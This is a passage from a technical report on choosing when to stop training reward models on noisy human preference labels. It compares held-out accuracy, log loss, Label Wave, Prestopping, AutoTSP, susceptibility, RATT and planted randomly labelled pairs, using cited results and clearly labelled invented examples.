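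|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 63% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.659 |
| Late | 80% | 65% | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.647 |

The early checkpoint has much lower log loss, even though the later one is right more often. The last column shows log loss after dividing all of a checkpoint's reward margins by the constant that minimizes its held-out loss, so that its confidence better matches its noisy accuracy. The later checkpoint then has both higher accuracy and lower log loss.

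*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains the disagreement by splitting log loss into two parts. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of those probabilities, so it measures how well the model separates the classes. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, calibration error, refinement error and total loss each reached their minimum at a different epoch. The paper recommends rescaling each checkpoint's predictions, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest resulting loss, and keeping the rescaled model. It also cites a finding by Guo and colleagues (2017) that log loss tends to overfit before accuracy does.

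For reward models, rescaled loss may have an advantage over accuracy because it uses the size of the margin between two responses, not just which one scored higher. It can therefore improve as a model becomes more certain of its correct choices and less certain of its mistakes. But a developer can only fit the rescaling constant to the recorded labels. Random flips in those labels make the rescaled margins smaller than clean labels would justify, and rescaling does not remove a length bias.

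Which measure to use also depends on whether it will end the run or only rank saved checkpoints. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers without added label noise for a fixed number of epochs, then compared each chosen checkpoint's test accuracy with the best in the run. For models trained with cross-entropy, the table gives the relative shortfall that only one run in twenty exceeded.

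| Data | When the checkpoint was chosen | By log loss | By accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | After the full run | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Images | With a patience of 20 epochs | 18.3% | 3.0% |
| Tables of data | After the full run | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Tables of data | With a patience of 20 epochs | 17.1% | 19.8% |

Accuracy was the better measure for ranking the checkpoints of a finished run, but on tabular data it was the worse measure for deciding when to stop training. One likely reason is that accuracy changes in steps. The smallest datasets left about 135 examples for validation, so one more correct answer raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and Apicella and colleagues did not count a tie as an improvement. A model could improve slowly for 20 epochs without getting one more validation example right.

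Stopping too soon probably also explains Toner and Storkey's CIFAR-10 result with confused classes, where training to the end beat early stopping with all six loss functions, whether the validation labels were noisy or clean. Noise in those labels can't be to blame, because the results were much the same with clean ones. A reward model usually trains for one to three epochs, so a developer can finish the run, save a checkpoint every few hundred updates and choose among them afterwards.

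### Splitting by prompt and annotator

The formula for noisy error also assumes that what a model memorizes in training doesn't help it predict the mistakes in the held-out labels. A random split of preference pairs can violate this assumption. In rankings like InstructGPT's, one overrated response can produce several wrong labels. A random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the held-out set, so a model that memorizes the response as good also predicts the wrong held-out labels. Memorization then raises noisy held-out accuracy, and training continues under this criterion. Keeping all pairs from the same prompt on one side of the split prevents this.

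Annotators' personal habits can leak in the same way. A reward model isn't given the annotator's identity, but it may be able to infer it from the text when annotators write their own prompts, as the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF did. The model could then learn that people who ask about certain topics like long answers, which would raise held-out accuracy if the same people labeled the held-out pairs. Holding out every pair from some annotators removes the benefit of learning individual tastes, but not of learning tastes that most annotators share. Where several people judged the same prompts, a developer has to drop the pairs that would put a prompt or a person in both the training and held-out sets.

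Grouping pairs by prompt also reduces the effective sample size. If the 2,000 held-out pairs come from 250 prompts with eight pairs each, and results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 1.3. The gap then falls from 2.8 standard errors to 2.2.

### The missing test on reward models

A limited search found no test of Noisy Early Stopping on reward models. The closest evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who got mixed results from early stopping with weak labels. Their comparison doesn't track noisy and clean accuracy through the same training run, so it can't show whether the two peaked at the same time.

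A direct test could use a large reward model's scores as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did, and flip some of the training and held-out labels. One set of runs would flip labels uniformly. A second set would flip the same number, but mostly in pairs where the worse response is longer. With uniform flips, the formula predicts that clean and noisy held-out accuracy will peak together, apart from sampling error. The second set would show whether reward models behave like the image classifiers, or whether clean accuracy peaks first while noisy accuracy keeps rising.

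## Stopping by changes in the model's predictions on its training data

Stopping by held-out accuracy leaves fewer pairs for training because some must be held out. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* proposes Label Wave, a method that needs no held-out set. It counts how many of the model's predictions on the training data have changed since the last measurement. The count tends to fall while a network learns the pattern that most labels share, and to rise when it starts fitting wrong labels. Label Wave keeps the checkpoint from the point where the count stops falling and starts to rise.

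### How Label Wave picks a checkpoint

Let ŷᵢ(t) be the label that the model predicts for training example i at measurement t. The number of prediction changes is

PC(t) = number of examples i for which ŷᵢ(t) ≠ ŷᵢ(t − 1)

The recorded labels don't appear in this formula, so mistakes in them affect the count only through what the model learns. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Train for a fixed number of updates, then record the model's prediction for every example.
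2. Count the predictions that differ from the previous measurement.
3. Average the last k counts.
4. If the average is the lowest so far, save the model and set the patience counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
5. When the counter reaches the chosen patience, stop and return the saved model.

Averaging the count removes some of the chance variation. In a test on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the count and test accuracy was −0.86 without averaging, −0.96 with an average over three epochs, and about −0.94 with an average over two, five or ten. But on a smooth curve, an average over three measurements reaches its minimum one measurement late.

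Once a network has memorized its training labels, its predictions stop changing, so the count of changed predictions falls a second time and may drop below its first minimum. A developer who sets the patience too high, or who picks the checkpoint with the lowest count after the run has finished, could end up with one that has fully memorized the labels.

### Why wrong labels make predictions less stable

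The Label Wave team found that when a network starts to memorize wrong labels, its predictions also change on many correctly labeled examples. They trained an image classifier on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images with 40% random label noise and counted the correctly labeled images that it classified correctly for eight epochs in a row. After test accuracy peaked, more than half of the correctly labeled images no longer met this criterion.

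The team attributes this to a stage they call learning confusing patterns, which comes between learning simple patterns and memorizing. The network is still learning general rules, but the wrong labels distort them, so fitting a mislabeled image also changes predictions on similar images. Fitting the hundred preference pairs would likewise change predictions on other responses that contain the same odd phrases. Later, the network can fit each example without disturbing the others, and the count falls again. The team doesn't know what triggers this last change.

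The count could rise too late. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6 in small networks trained at a constant learning rate with 20% to 80% of labels corrupted. At epoch 5, the networks had fitted at most 3% of the wrong labels. If the count rises only after a network has fitted many wrong labels, the best checkpoint has already passed.

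### Results on images and text

In the Label Wave experiments, this delay reduced test accuracy only slightly. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise, averaged over five runs.

| How the checkpoint was chosen | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best checkpoint, known only from the test set | 81.76% |
| Label Wave | 81.61% |
| Accuracy on a held-out 5% of the images | 80.29% |
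| Accuracy on a held-out 10% | 79.93% |
| Accuracy on a held-out 20% | 78.94% |
| Accuracy on a held-out 30% | 77.38% |

Most of Label Wave's advantage over the larger held-out sets probably comes from training on more data. In other tests, where the team seems to have trained on only 80% of the images, Label Wave's checkpoint scored about 79.5%. That is roughly half a point better than selection on the held-out 20%, compared with a difference of 2.7 points in the table.

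The team also varied the network, the optimizer, the batch size and the noise rate, from 10% to 80%. The average gap between Label Wave's checkpoint and the best one was always below one percentage point. (Some figures must be misprints, because in two settings the chosen checkpoint scores higher than the best checkpoint.)

Label Wave also worked when people had made the labeling errors. On a version of CIFAR-10 that people had relabeled with about 40% errors, the checkpoint it chose reached 75.98% accuracy, compared with 76.23% for the best checkpoint. On Clothing1M, the shopping dataset, the chosen checkpoint reached 70.12% and the best 70.56%. On the only text dataset, news articles sorted by theme, they reached 42.06% and 42.58%. The text classifier was a three-layer network on top of ready-made word vectors, so this result is little evidence of how well Label Wave would work for pretrained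 language models.

According to the paper, Label Wave doesn't apply when there is very little label noise, or when strong regularization (training techniques that discourage memorization) removes the confusing stage. Early stopping may be unnecessary in these cases. Label Wave still worked with ordinary regularization using dropout and mixup (which blends pairs of training images), choosing a checkpoint 0.4 points below the best.

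If the number of changed predictions never rises, the labels may be nearly clean, or the reward model may have learned a rule that reproduces the annotators' mistakes. For example, a reward model that always prefers the longer response makes very stable predictions.

### Earlier rules based on training accuracy

Two older methods also choose the stopping point from the training data, but they use the model's agreement with the recorded labels. The simpler one is Prestopping, from *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020). It stops when the training error has fallen to the known noise rate, so with 20% wrong labels it stops at 80% agreement. Training then resumes on only the examples whose recorded label matches most of the network's last ten predictions.

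The rule assumes that the network fits every correct label before any wrong one. Song and colleagues define the best stopping point as the moment when the share of fitted labels that are correct equals the share of correct labels that the network has fitted. Both shares have the same numerator, so they are equal whenever the number of fitted labels equals the number of correct labels. This happens at about 80% agreement, whatever order the network fits the labels in. The rule therefore finds the intended point even when its assumption fails, but the network may have fitted many wrong labels by then.

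In the invented training curve from the start of this report, clean accuracy peaks after epoch 1, but agreement doesn't reach 80% until just after epoch 2. Song and colleagues also found that the rule did worse than choosing the stopping point with a clean validation set, and they suggest stopping slightly earlier than the rule does.

The rule also depends on the flip rate, which is uncertain. The highest estimate for HH-RLHF, 39%, would mean stopping when the model agrees with 61% of the training labels. But the standard reward model that Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained on that dataset agreed with the recorded labels on 68% of unseen pairs, so the rule would stop it before it had learned the general pattern.

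*Identifying Training Stop Point with Noisy Labeled Data* (Kamabattula, Devarajan and colleagues, 2020) introduced AutoTSP, an algorithm that doesn't require knowing the noise rate. Over blocks of a few epochs, it separately adds up the increases and decreases in training accuracy from one epoch to the next. For each total, it finds the first block where that total drops below its average for the run. These two blocks mark the ends of a region in which to stop.

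Within the region, AutoTSP counts an epoch as harmful if it raises the best training accuracy so far by less than a threshold, on the assumption that the network is mostly fitting wrong labels by then. It picks the point where later gains most outweigh these epochs. Because the algorithm needs averages over the whole run, it can choose among saved checkpoints but can't end training early.

The table compares test accuracies. In the rows with similar classes confused, every wrong label is the next class in the list.

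| Dataset, noise and network | Best checkpoint | AutoTSP | Known noise rate | No stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% random, 110 layers | 75.9% | 75.9% | 70.7% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% next class, 110 layers | 77.8% | 76.3% | 73.6% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random, 9 layers | 52.0% | 42.1% | 47.6% | 29.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% next class, 32 layers | 42.9% | 33.2% | 38.6% | 38.1% |

AutoTSP often found the exact best checkpoint, but in the last row it did worse than not stopping early. Its results also depend on its threshold more than Kamabattula and colleagues suggest. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels moved to the next class, their chosen threshold of 0.5 gave 88.3%, while 0.2 and 0.8 both gave 84.9%. Label Wave has fewer settings and can end a run early, but neither paper compares the two methods directly.

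Rules based on training accuracy don't serve their purpose in a one-epoch run. If a developer scores each batch just before the model trains on it, the model has not yet seen those pairs, so training accuracy is the same as accuracy on held-out pairs with noisy labels. At a flip rate of 20%, it would probably never reach the 80% at which Prestopping would stop the run.

### Counting changes when each pair appears once

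A reward model's prediction on a pair changes when the reward margin changes sign. Training for one epoch uses each pair only once, so there is no earlier prediction to compare. Scoring a fixed set of pairs every few hundred updates solves this.

The set used to count prediction changes can be fairly small. On CIFAR-10, with subsets of 250 to 16,000 training images, ranking checkpoints by Label Wave's count was more accurate than ranking them by held-out accuracy on the same images. Scoring 2,000 pairs every 200 updates would add about 5% to the compute for a 1,500-update epoch with batches of 64, if training on a pair takes three times as much compute as scoring it.

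The tracked pairs don't need labels, so they could be new prompts with two responses each, but these would detect only the side effects of memorization. Tracking training pairs would also detect direct memorization. During the first epoch, though, the model would have trained on some of the tracked pairs and not others, and this mix would keep changing. Putting the tracked pairs in the first few batches and starting the count after those batches would avoid this.

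A reward model can fit some labels individually after a single pass through its training data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion parameters for three epochs on two human preference datasets. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when training returned to pairs the models had already seen. Validation accuracy was highest after one epoch, at 65% and 72% on the two datasets, and had fallen to 63% and 69% after three.

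Some of this memorization would not change any predictions. Verhoeven and colleagues found that training on a pair helped most when people had a strong preference between the responses. They suggest the models were increasing margins on pairs they already ranked correctly. A margin that grows from 1 to 4 lowers the loss but doesn't change which response the model prefers, so Label Wave would not detect it.

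### An invented run

The next table applies Label Wave to invented counts for 2,000 tracked pairs. The run lasts two epochs of 1,500 updates each at a constant learning rate. The developer averages three counts and sets the patience to two. The last column shows what the averages would have been if the learning rate had followed a cosine schedule and each count had shrunk in proportion to the learning rate.

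| Updates | Changed predictions | Average of last three | Patience counter | Average with cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 420 | – | – | – |
| 600 | 300 | – | – | – |
| 800 | 240 | 320 | 0 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 240 | 0 | 211 |
| 1,200 | 150 | 190 | 0 | 153 |
| 1,400 | 165 | 165 | 0 | 116 |
| 1,600 | 135 | 150 | 0 | 91 |
| 1,800 | 171 | 157 | 1 | 78 |
| 2,000 | 210 | 172 | 2 | 66 |

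At a constant learning rate, training stops after 2,000 updates and the developer keeps the checkpoint from update 1,600. Without averaging, a patience of one would have ended the run at update 1,400, when the count rose from 150 to 165. A count of 150 out of 2,000 has a standard error of about 12, so that rise could easily be due to chance.

With the cosine schedule, the average falls throughout the run, so the rule never stops it. Smaller updates change fewer predictions, which hides the increase that memorization causes. This is a serious obstacle because cosine schedules are common for reward models. Cohere used one, and so does *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains for one or two epochs. The standard Label Wave setup kept the learning rate fixed within each run.

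A lower learning rate doesn't necessarily mean less memorization. In *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021), an image classifier memorized many more wrong labels after its learning rate dropped at epoch 75. A developer could divide each count by the average learning rate since the last measurement, which would restore the minimum in the invented run. But real counts may not shrink in exact proportion to the learning rate, and near the end of the schedule the correction would magnify chance variation. A constant learning rate is simpler, but the count should still begin after the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero, because the small early updates could create a false minimum.

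### Which labels cause the changes

Reward models make many more mistakes than the image classifiers in these experiments, so a rising count is weaker evidence that they are fitting wrong labels. Suppose a model with 74% clean accuracy trains on 100 pairs, 20 of them flipped at random. It disagrees with about 15 of the 20 wrong labels and 21 of the 80 correct ones. To memorize every label, it must change all 36 predictions, and about 21 of those changes are toward correct labels.

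On CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, a classifier with 82% accuracy would disagree with about 39 of the 40 wrong labels in every 100 images and 11 of the 60 correct ones. Wrong labels would therefore account for more than three quarters of the changes in its predictions. A reward model that relies on an odd phrase to fit a difficult correct label may still do worse on unseen pairs, so the number of changes could be a useful general sign of memorization, but it would not show that annotator noise was the cause.

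### Pretrained models may have no clear minimum

Label Wave relies on many predictions changing during training, but the predictions of pretrained language models can be very stable. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained networks to find the names of people, places and organizations in text. They counted an example as forgotten if a network got it right after one epoch and wrong after the next. On a standard news dataset, BERT, an early pretrained language model, forgot 3% of the examples at least once. The same network without pretraining forgot 10%, and an older type of network forgot 71%.

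Tänzer and colleagues found that when some labels were randomly wrong, BERT first learned the task, then stayed at about the same accuracy for several epochs before it began to memorize. The plateau was shorter when there was more noise. The number of changed predictions would probably be low and flat during the plateau, so its minimum would fall at a random point. That would do little harm, because performance was close to its best throughout the plateau.

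The plateau may not appear when the labeling mistakes are real. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) trained a larger language model on the same kind of task with labels from experts, crowdworkers, automatic methods and another language model. The model memorized real mistakes immediately but simulated ones only after a delay. The simulated mistakes matched the real ones in how often each type of name was confused with another, but not in which words were affected. Real annotators made plausible errors, such as labeling "Swiss" as a location, whereas the simulation labeled "Grand Prix" as one.

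If a reward model learns plausible mistakes together with the correct labels, its predictions may settle without passing through a confusing stage. Label Wave's success with human labeling errors on images doesn't rule this out, because those networks were not pretrained language models.

### No trial on preference data

A limited search found no trial of Label Wave, AutoTSP or Prestopping on preference data. The closest rule is probably Brown and colleagues', which stops training when the training loss levels off and does not track individual predictions. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies models that reverse a preference when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning. It does not study how a model's preferences change between checkpoints.

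The training setup of Verhoeven and colleagues would suit a first trial of Label Wave. It uses a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, validation accuracy falls after the first epoch, and the 25 runs on each dataset would show how much the chosen checkpoint varies. Label Wave should pick a checkpoint near the end of the first epoch in most runs. To test whether wrong labels cause the rise in the count of changed predictions, one could repeat the runs with an extra 20% of the labels flipped at random. If wrong labels are the cause, the rise should be larger or come earlier, and most of the additional changes should be on the flipped pairs.

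## Measuring memorization with randomly labeled pairs

A rising count of prediction changes can mean either that a reward model is fitting wrong labels or that it is fitting difficult correct ones. To check for memorization directly, a developer can add pairs labeled by coin toss (planted pairs, from here on) to the training data. These labels have no connection to the text, so the model can agree with clearly more than half of them only by memorizing. The developer doesn't need to know which of the annotators' labels are wrong.

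Two methods for classifiers build on this idea. Susceptibility tests how readily a copy of the model fits a randomly labeled batch. RATT mixes randomly labeled examples into the training data and uses them to compute an upper bound on the model's true error. A limited search found no test of either method on preference data.

### Susceptibility: one training step on a copy

Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, further trained two image classifiers on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat". The classifier originally trained on clean labels, which had 95% test accuracy, took 99 steps to adopt the wrong label. The one originally trained with half the labels randomized, which had 58% test accuracy, took two. When the new picture was labeled correctly, the more accurate classifier usually learned the label faster.

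Susceptibility is a cheaper version of this test:

1. Give random labels to one batch of inputs, typically 128.
2. At each measurement, compute the model's loss on this batch.
3. Copy the model, train the copy for one step on the batch, and compute the loss again.
4. Record the drop in loss, discard the copy and continue ordinary training with the original.

The susceptibility ζ at measurement t is the average drop so far:

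ζ(t) = (1/t) Σ [L(W_τ) − L(W′_τ)], summed over τ = 1, …, t

Here L is the loss on the random batch, W_τ is the model at measurement τ, and W′_τ is the copy after its one step. A larger value means the model fits random labels more easily. Only the copy trains on these labels, so the measurement does not harm the original model.

Forouzesh and colleagues average over the whole run because a single step has little effect once the learning rate has decayed. However, this makes the average slow to reflect a change. If a drop of 0.10 follows ten drops of 0.02, the average rises only from 0.02 to 0.027.

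Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomized, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the mislabeled training images, which directly measures memorization. The correlation was 0.63 when 10% of the labels were randomized.

A model that always gives the same answer memorizes nothing, so low susceptibility alone doesn't make a model good. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore select models with above-average training accuracy and below-average susceptibility. On CIFAR-10, these models averaged 76% test accuracy, compared with 71% for models with high training accuracy and high susceptibility. Selecting models using the true labels gave 78%. On Clothing1M, where the labeling errors are real, the selected models averaged 61.8% and the more susceptible ones 57.9%.

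They also compared the method with accuracy on held-out data with noisy labels. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of models matched the ranking by test accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Examples used for the measurement | Noisy held-out accuracy | Susceptibility and training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 1,024 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

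The last column covers only the least susceptible half of the models, so the ranking tasks may not have been equally hard for the two methods. Noisy held-out accuracy was the better guide with 10,000 examples.

Most of these results compare different models, but a developer deciding when to stop must compare checkpoints from one run. For this, Forouzesh and colleagues suggest taking a checkpoint from before susceptibility rises sharply, or the last one if it never does. In their plots, susceptibility rose sharply as the models fit mislabeled images.

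A reward model's susceptibility could rise without the model memorizing anything. If the model gives one response a probability of 0.95 in every pair, its average loss on random labels is about 1.52, and it can lower that loss toward 0.69 just by becoming less confident. A second epoch that only increased the reward margins might therefore raise susceptibility. Scaling each checkpoint's margins to the same average size before the test step should reduce this effect.

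### RATT: random labels mixed into training

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, train the model itself on random labels. The name stands for "Randomly Assign, Train and Track". They add m randomly labeled examples to n ordinary ones, train as usual, and measure the model's error on each group. For two classes, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on unseen examples ≤ E_S + (1 − 2E_R) + (√2·E_R + 2 + m/2n)·√(ln(4/δ)/m)

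where E_S is the training error on the ordinary examples and E_R the error on the randomly labeled ones.

The middle term, 1 − 2E_R, measures memorization. If the model gets 50% of the random labels wrong, the term is 0, and the ordinary training error is a fair estimate of the error on unseen examples. At 47%, the term is 0.06, which adds six percentage points to the bound. If the model fits every random label, the term is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

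The first two terms follow from the model's error on the incorrect labels. About half of the random labels are correct by chance, and the model should fit those as well as it fits ordinary labels, with error E_S. Since E_R averages the errors on the correct and incorrect labels, the error on the incorrect ones must be 2E_R − E_S. With two classes, a model that disagrees with an incorrect label predicts the correct class. Training on an incorrect label pushes the model toward that label, so the model should predict the correct class at least as often on unseen examples as on the incorrectly labeled ones. Its error on unseen examples is then at most 1 − (2E_R − E_S), which equals E_S + (1 − 2E_R).

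The theorem assumes that both groups of examples come from the same source, that there are fewer random examples than ordinary ones, and that training finds the model with the fewest training errors. Gradient descent on a neural network isn't guaranteed to find that model. Garg and colleagues prove a similar bound for linear models, but for deep networks they have to assume, rather than prove, that the network's error on wrong labels it trained on is no higher than on unseen wrong labels, apart from sampling error. This assumption seems mild, and the bound held in all their experiments.

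In those experiments, there were 20% as many randomly labeled examples as ordinary ones. BERT, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, had a guaranteed accuracy of 79.8% and an actual accuracy of 88.0%. The guarantee was informative only with early stopping or strong regularization, because with further training the networks fitted the random labels.

### When the ordinary labels are noisy too

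Garg and colleagues call the ordinary labels clean, but their proof only requires that unseen examples be labeled by the same process. With preference data, "error" then means disagreement with the labels the same annotators would have recorded, so the bound limits how badly the model predicts those labels, including the annotators' mistakes.

The invented training curve, which has a flip rate of 20%, illustrates this. The example assumes that the model's prediction always matches the label on a memorized pair, that the model scores all other training pairs as it would unseen ones, and that it memorizes planted and ordinary pairs at the same rate. The middle term then equals the share of pairs the model has memorized. The table omits the sampling term.

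| Epochs completed | Agreement with recorded labels, training pairs | Agreement with planted labels | 1 − 2E_R | Guaranteed agreement, unseen pairs | Actual agreement, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| 1 | 66% | 52.2% | 0.04 | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 79% | 71.5% | 0.43 | 36.1% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 91% | 88.5% | 0.77 | 14.0% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 97% | 96.3% | 0.93 | 4.3% | 59.0% |

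The guarantee is close to the actual agreement during the first epoch and useless from the second epoch on. Under these assumptions, it equals the actual agreement multiplied by the share of pairs the model has not memorized. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest guarantee therefore penalizes all memorization, harmful or not, and will tend to stop early. Here the guarantee is slightly higher at half an epoch than at a full epoch, although the full-epoch checkpoint is better, and it is clearly lower at the later checkpoints.

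The guarantee also limits the clean error, through a conversion that requires uniform flips. After one epoch the noisy error is at most 38.5%, so the clean error is at most (0.385 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 31%. The actual clean error is 26%.

### A procedure for reward models

Both methods carry over to preference pairs without much change, since a pair has two possible labels:

1. Draw new prompts from the source that supplied the ordinary ones, and generate two responses to each with the same models. Planted pairs that look different might be easier or harder to memorize.
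2. Toss a coin for each pair and record the assigned label. Keep the same label in every epoch, because labels that change can't be memorized.
3. Spread most of these pairs evenly through the training data, and set one batch aside for measuring susceptibility.
4. List the planted pairs separately in the logs, so that they don't distort the ordinary training accuracy.
5. At each checkpoint, measure agreement with the assigned labels on the planted pairs that the model has already trained on. Measure agreement with the recorded labels on ordinary pairs that it has seen equally often.
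6. Keep the checkpoint with the highest value of ordinary agreement minus (1 − 2E_R), or the last one before planted agreement rises clearly above 50%.

In a one-epoch run, the model's agreement with the planted random labels may stay at 50%. Cohere's reward models collapsed only in the second epoch, which suggests that agreement would jump then. Flat agreement during the first epoch would confirm that the model has memorized little, but it wouldn't help to choose among that epoch's checkpoints.

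### What 1,000 planted pairs can show

A model that has memorized nothing agrees with each random label with probability one half. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of its agreement is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so its agreement falls between roughly 47% and 53% in 95% of cases. An error of 47%, which means 53% agreement, is therefore barely distinguishable from chance. At that error, 1 − 2E_R is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.03, twice that of the agreement. The standard error of agreement falls to 1 point with 2,500 pairs and to half a point with 10,000.

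The developer can remove some of the chance variation by subtracting the agreement measured before the model trained on the planted pairs. If the model has since changed its preference on 150 of the 1,000 pairs, then without memorization each change is equally likely to be toward or away from the assigned label. The standard error of the difference is therefore √150 / 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points.

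Another useful measure is the average margin in favor of the assigned response, which has an expected value of zero without memorization. It also reflects labels that the model has started to fit but that haven't yet changed which response it prefers. If margins follow a bell curve and memorization shifts them all slightly, the average margin over 1,000 pairs detects memorization about as reliably as the agreement rate over 1,570 pairs.

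With 1,000 planted pairs among 100,000 ordinary ones, a developer can notice memorization but can't prove a useful bound. At δ = 0.1, the sampling term in RATT is about 16 points. Adding it to the 38.5% from the invented curve gives an error bound of about 55%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of guessing. With 20,000 planted pairs, the sampling term would be about 4 points. The term hardly changes between checkpoints, so a developer can ignore it when ranking them.

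### What the added noise costs

Labels assigned by coin toss are right about half the time, so 1,000 planted pairs add only about 500 wrong labels to a dataset of 100,000. If annotators would choose a response with probability 0.8, a model that learns this probability from the combined data should predict 0.797, which lowers the margin from 1.39 to 1.37. With 20,000 planted pairs, the prediction falls to 0.75 and the margin to 1.10.

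Experiments with noisier labels suggest that the smaller addition is harmless. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), randomly swapping 10% of HH-RLHF labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average margin was more sensitive. For a model with 86 million parameters, it halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and for one with 2 billion, when about 33% were. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise reports that reward models stay fairly accurate until 30 to 40% of labels are swapped, while their predicted probabilities move toward 0.5.

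Planting many randomly labeled pairs lowers the model's accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with 8 billion parameters was trained for five epochs with half its labels replaced by arbitrary ones. It averaged 75.7% on RewardBench, a reward model benchmark, compared with 84.3% without added noise. Flipping half of the labels is much worse than randomizing half, because it leaves no information about the clean label. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley-Terry model then falls to chance. Garg and colleagues' BERT classifier reached 88.0% when trained with 20% extra randomly labeled examples, while the best checkpoint without them reached 92.5%, although part of that gap may come from the choice of stopping point. DPO may tolerate less noise. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO's accuracy dropped sharply as the share of flipped labels grew.

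A third method trains only an extra output layer on random labels, which keeps the noise out of the rest of the model. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) trains this layer to predict a random label for every training example from the network's internal features. On ImageNet, the layer's accuracy began to rise shortly before training and test accuracy diverged, and it reached about 70% by the end.

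This layer needs many possible labels, 100,000 in the ImageNet experiments, because a small layer can't fit random labels on a large dataset even when the features would allow it. A pretrained language model's features may also distinguish individual texts before reward training begins. The layer would then score well from the start, and a developer would have to track the increase in its score instead of the score itself.

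### Memorization that does no harm

Becker and colleagues also penalized networks for features that made the random labels predictable. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class, it lowered test accuracy. They argue that when a class has few examples, remembering each one helps the network recognize similar images later. When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, suppressing memorization clearly helped.

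Rising agreement with the planted random labels shows that the model has started to memorize. This is weaker evidence for stopping than falling held-out accuracy, because the harm from memorization depends on how many of the ordinary labels are wrong and how much the model gains from remembering unusual but correct pairs. A model trained on a preference dataset with many rare topics might benefit from some memorization.

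Planted pairs also can't identify which real pairs a reward model has memorized, though they can measure how much it memorizes overall. On CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between an image's random-label accuracy and a score for how much a network must train on that image to classify it correctly.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The main objection to this method is that random labels resemble only the least dangerous kind of annotator error. They share no pattern, so a reward model can leave them unfitted while it learns every systematic error in the data. Merdjanovska and colleagues' language model fitted real annotators' mistakes sooner than simulated ones, so waiting for it to fit randomly labeled examples would probably have meant stopping too late.

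Ranking models by their RATT guarantees can even select the wrong one. If neither the perfect model nor the biased one in the earlier length example has memorized anything, both agree with half of the planted labels. Apart from the sampling term, their guarantees then equal their noisy accuracies, 78% for the perfect model and 86% for the biased one, so the biased model ranks higher. Planted pairs would be just as uninformative about the decline that Burns and colleagues saw within a single epoch.

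The results on real labeling errors in images weaken the objection somewhat. Mistakes in Clothing1M depend on the picture, yet low susceptibility was still associated with higher test accuracy. Forouzesh and colleagues also tested synthetic errors that favored certain wrong classes, and the models they selected averaged 66.3%, close to the 66.8% from selection with true labels. Those networks evidently had to memorize at least some of the patterned errors. Reward models have less need to memorize such errors, because a preference for length or compliance is easy to generalize. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied too heavily on both when judging unseen pairs.

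### Planting a known bias

Planting wrong labels that do follow a pattern would partly address this, but I found no test of the idea. In the closest experiment, Wu swapped 30% of labels, either on the pairs with the smallest margins or on those with the largest. Swaps on the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swaps on the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. Wu measured the damage from these errors but did not use them as a warning during training.

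A developer could build such a gauge from pairs of identical responses by adding a harmless closing sentence to one response in each pair and always labeling that one as preferred. They would then test the model on unseen pairs of the same form. If the model starts to prefer the closing sentence before held-out accuracy levels off, stopping early is unlikely to prevent it from learning real biases that are as common and as easy to detect. If it learns this preference much later, an earlier checkpoint may avoid those biases.

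The planted bias must be about as strong as the real bias it simulates. Suppose that in 10,000 of 50,000 pairs the worse response is longer, and annotators choose it 70% of the time. At the start of training, when every residual is 0.5, the net pull toward length on those pairs is 0.5 × (7,000 − 3,000) = 2,000. If the planted labels always favor the response with the closing sentence, matching that pull takes 4,000 planted pairs, or 8% of the dataset. Planting only a few hundred would make the length bias look slower to learn than it is.

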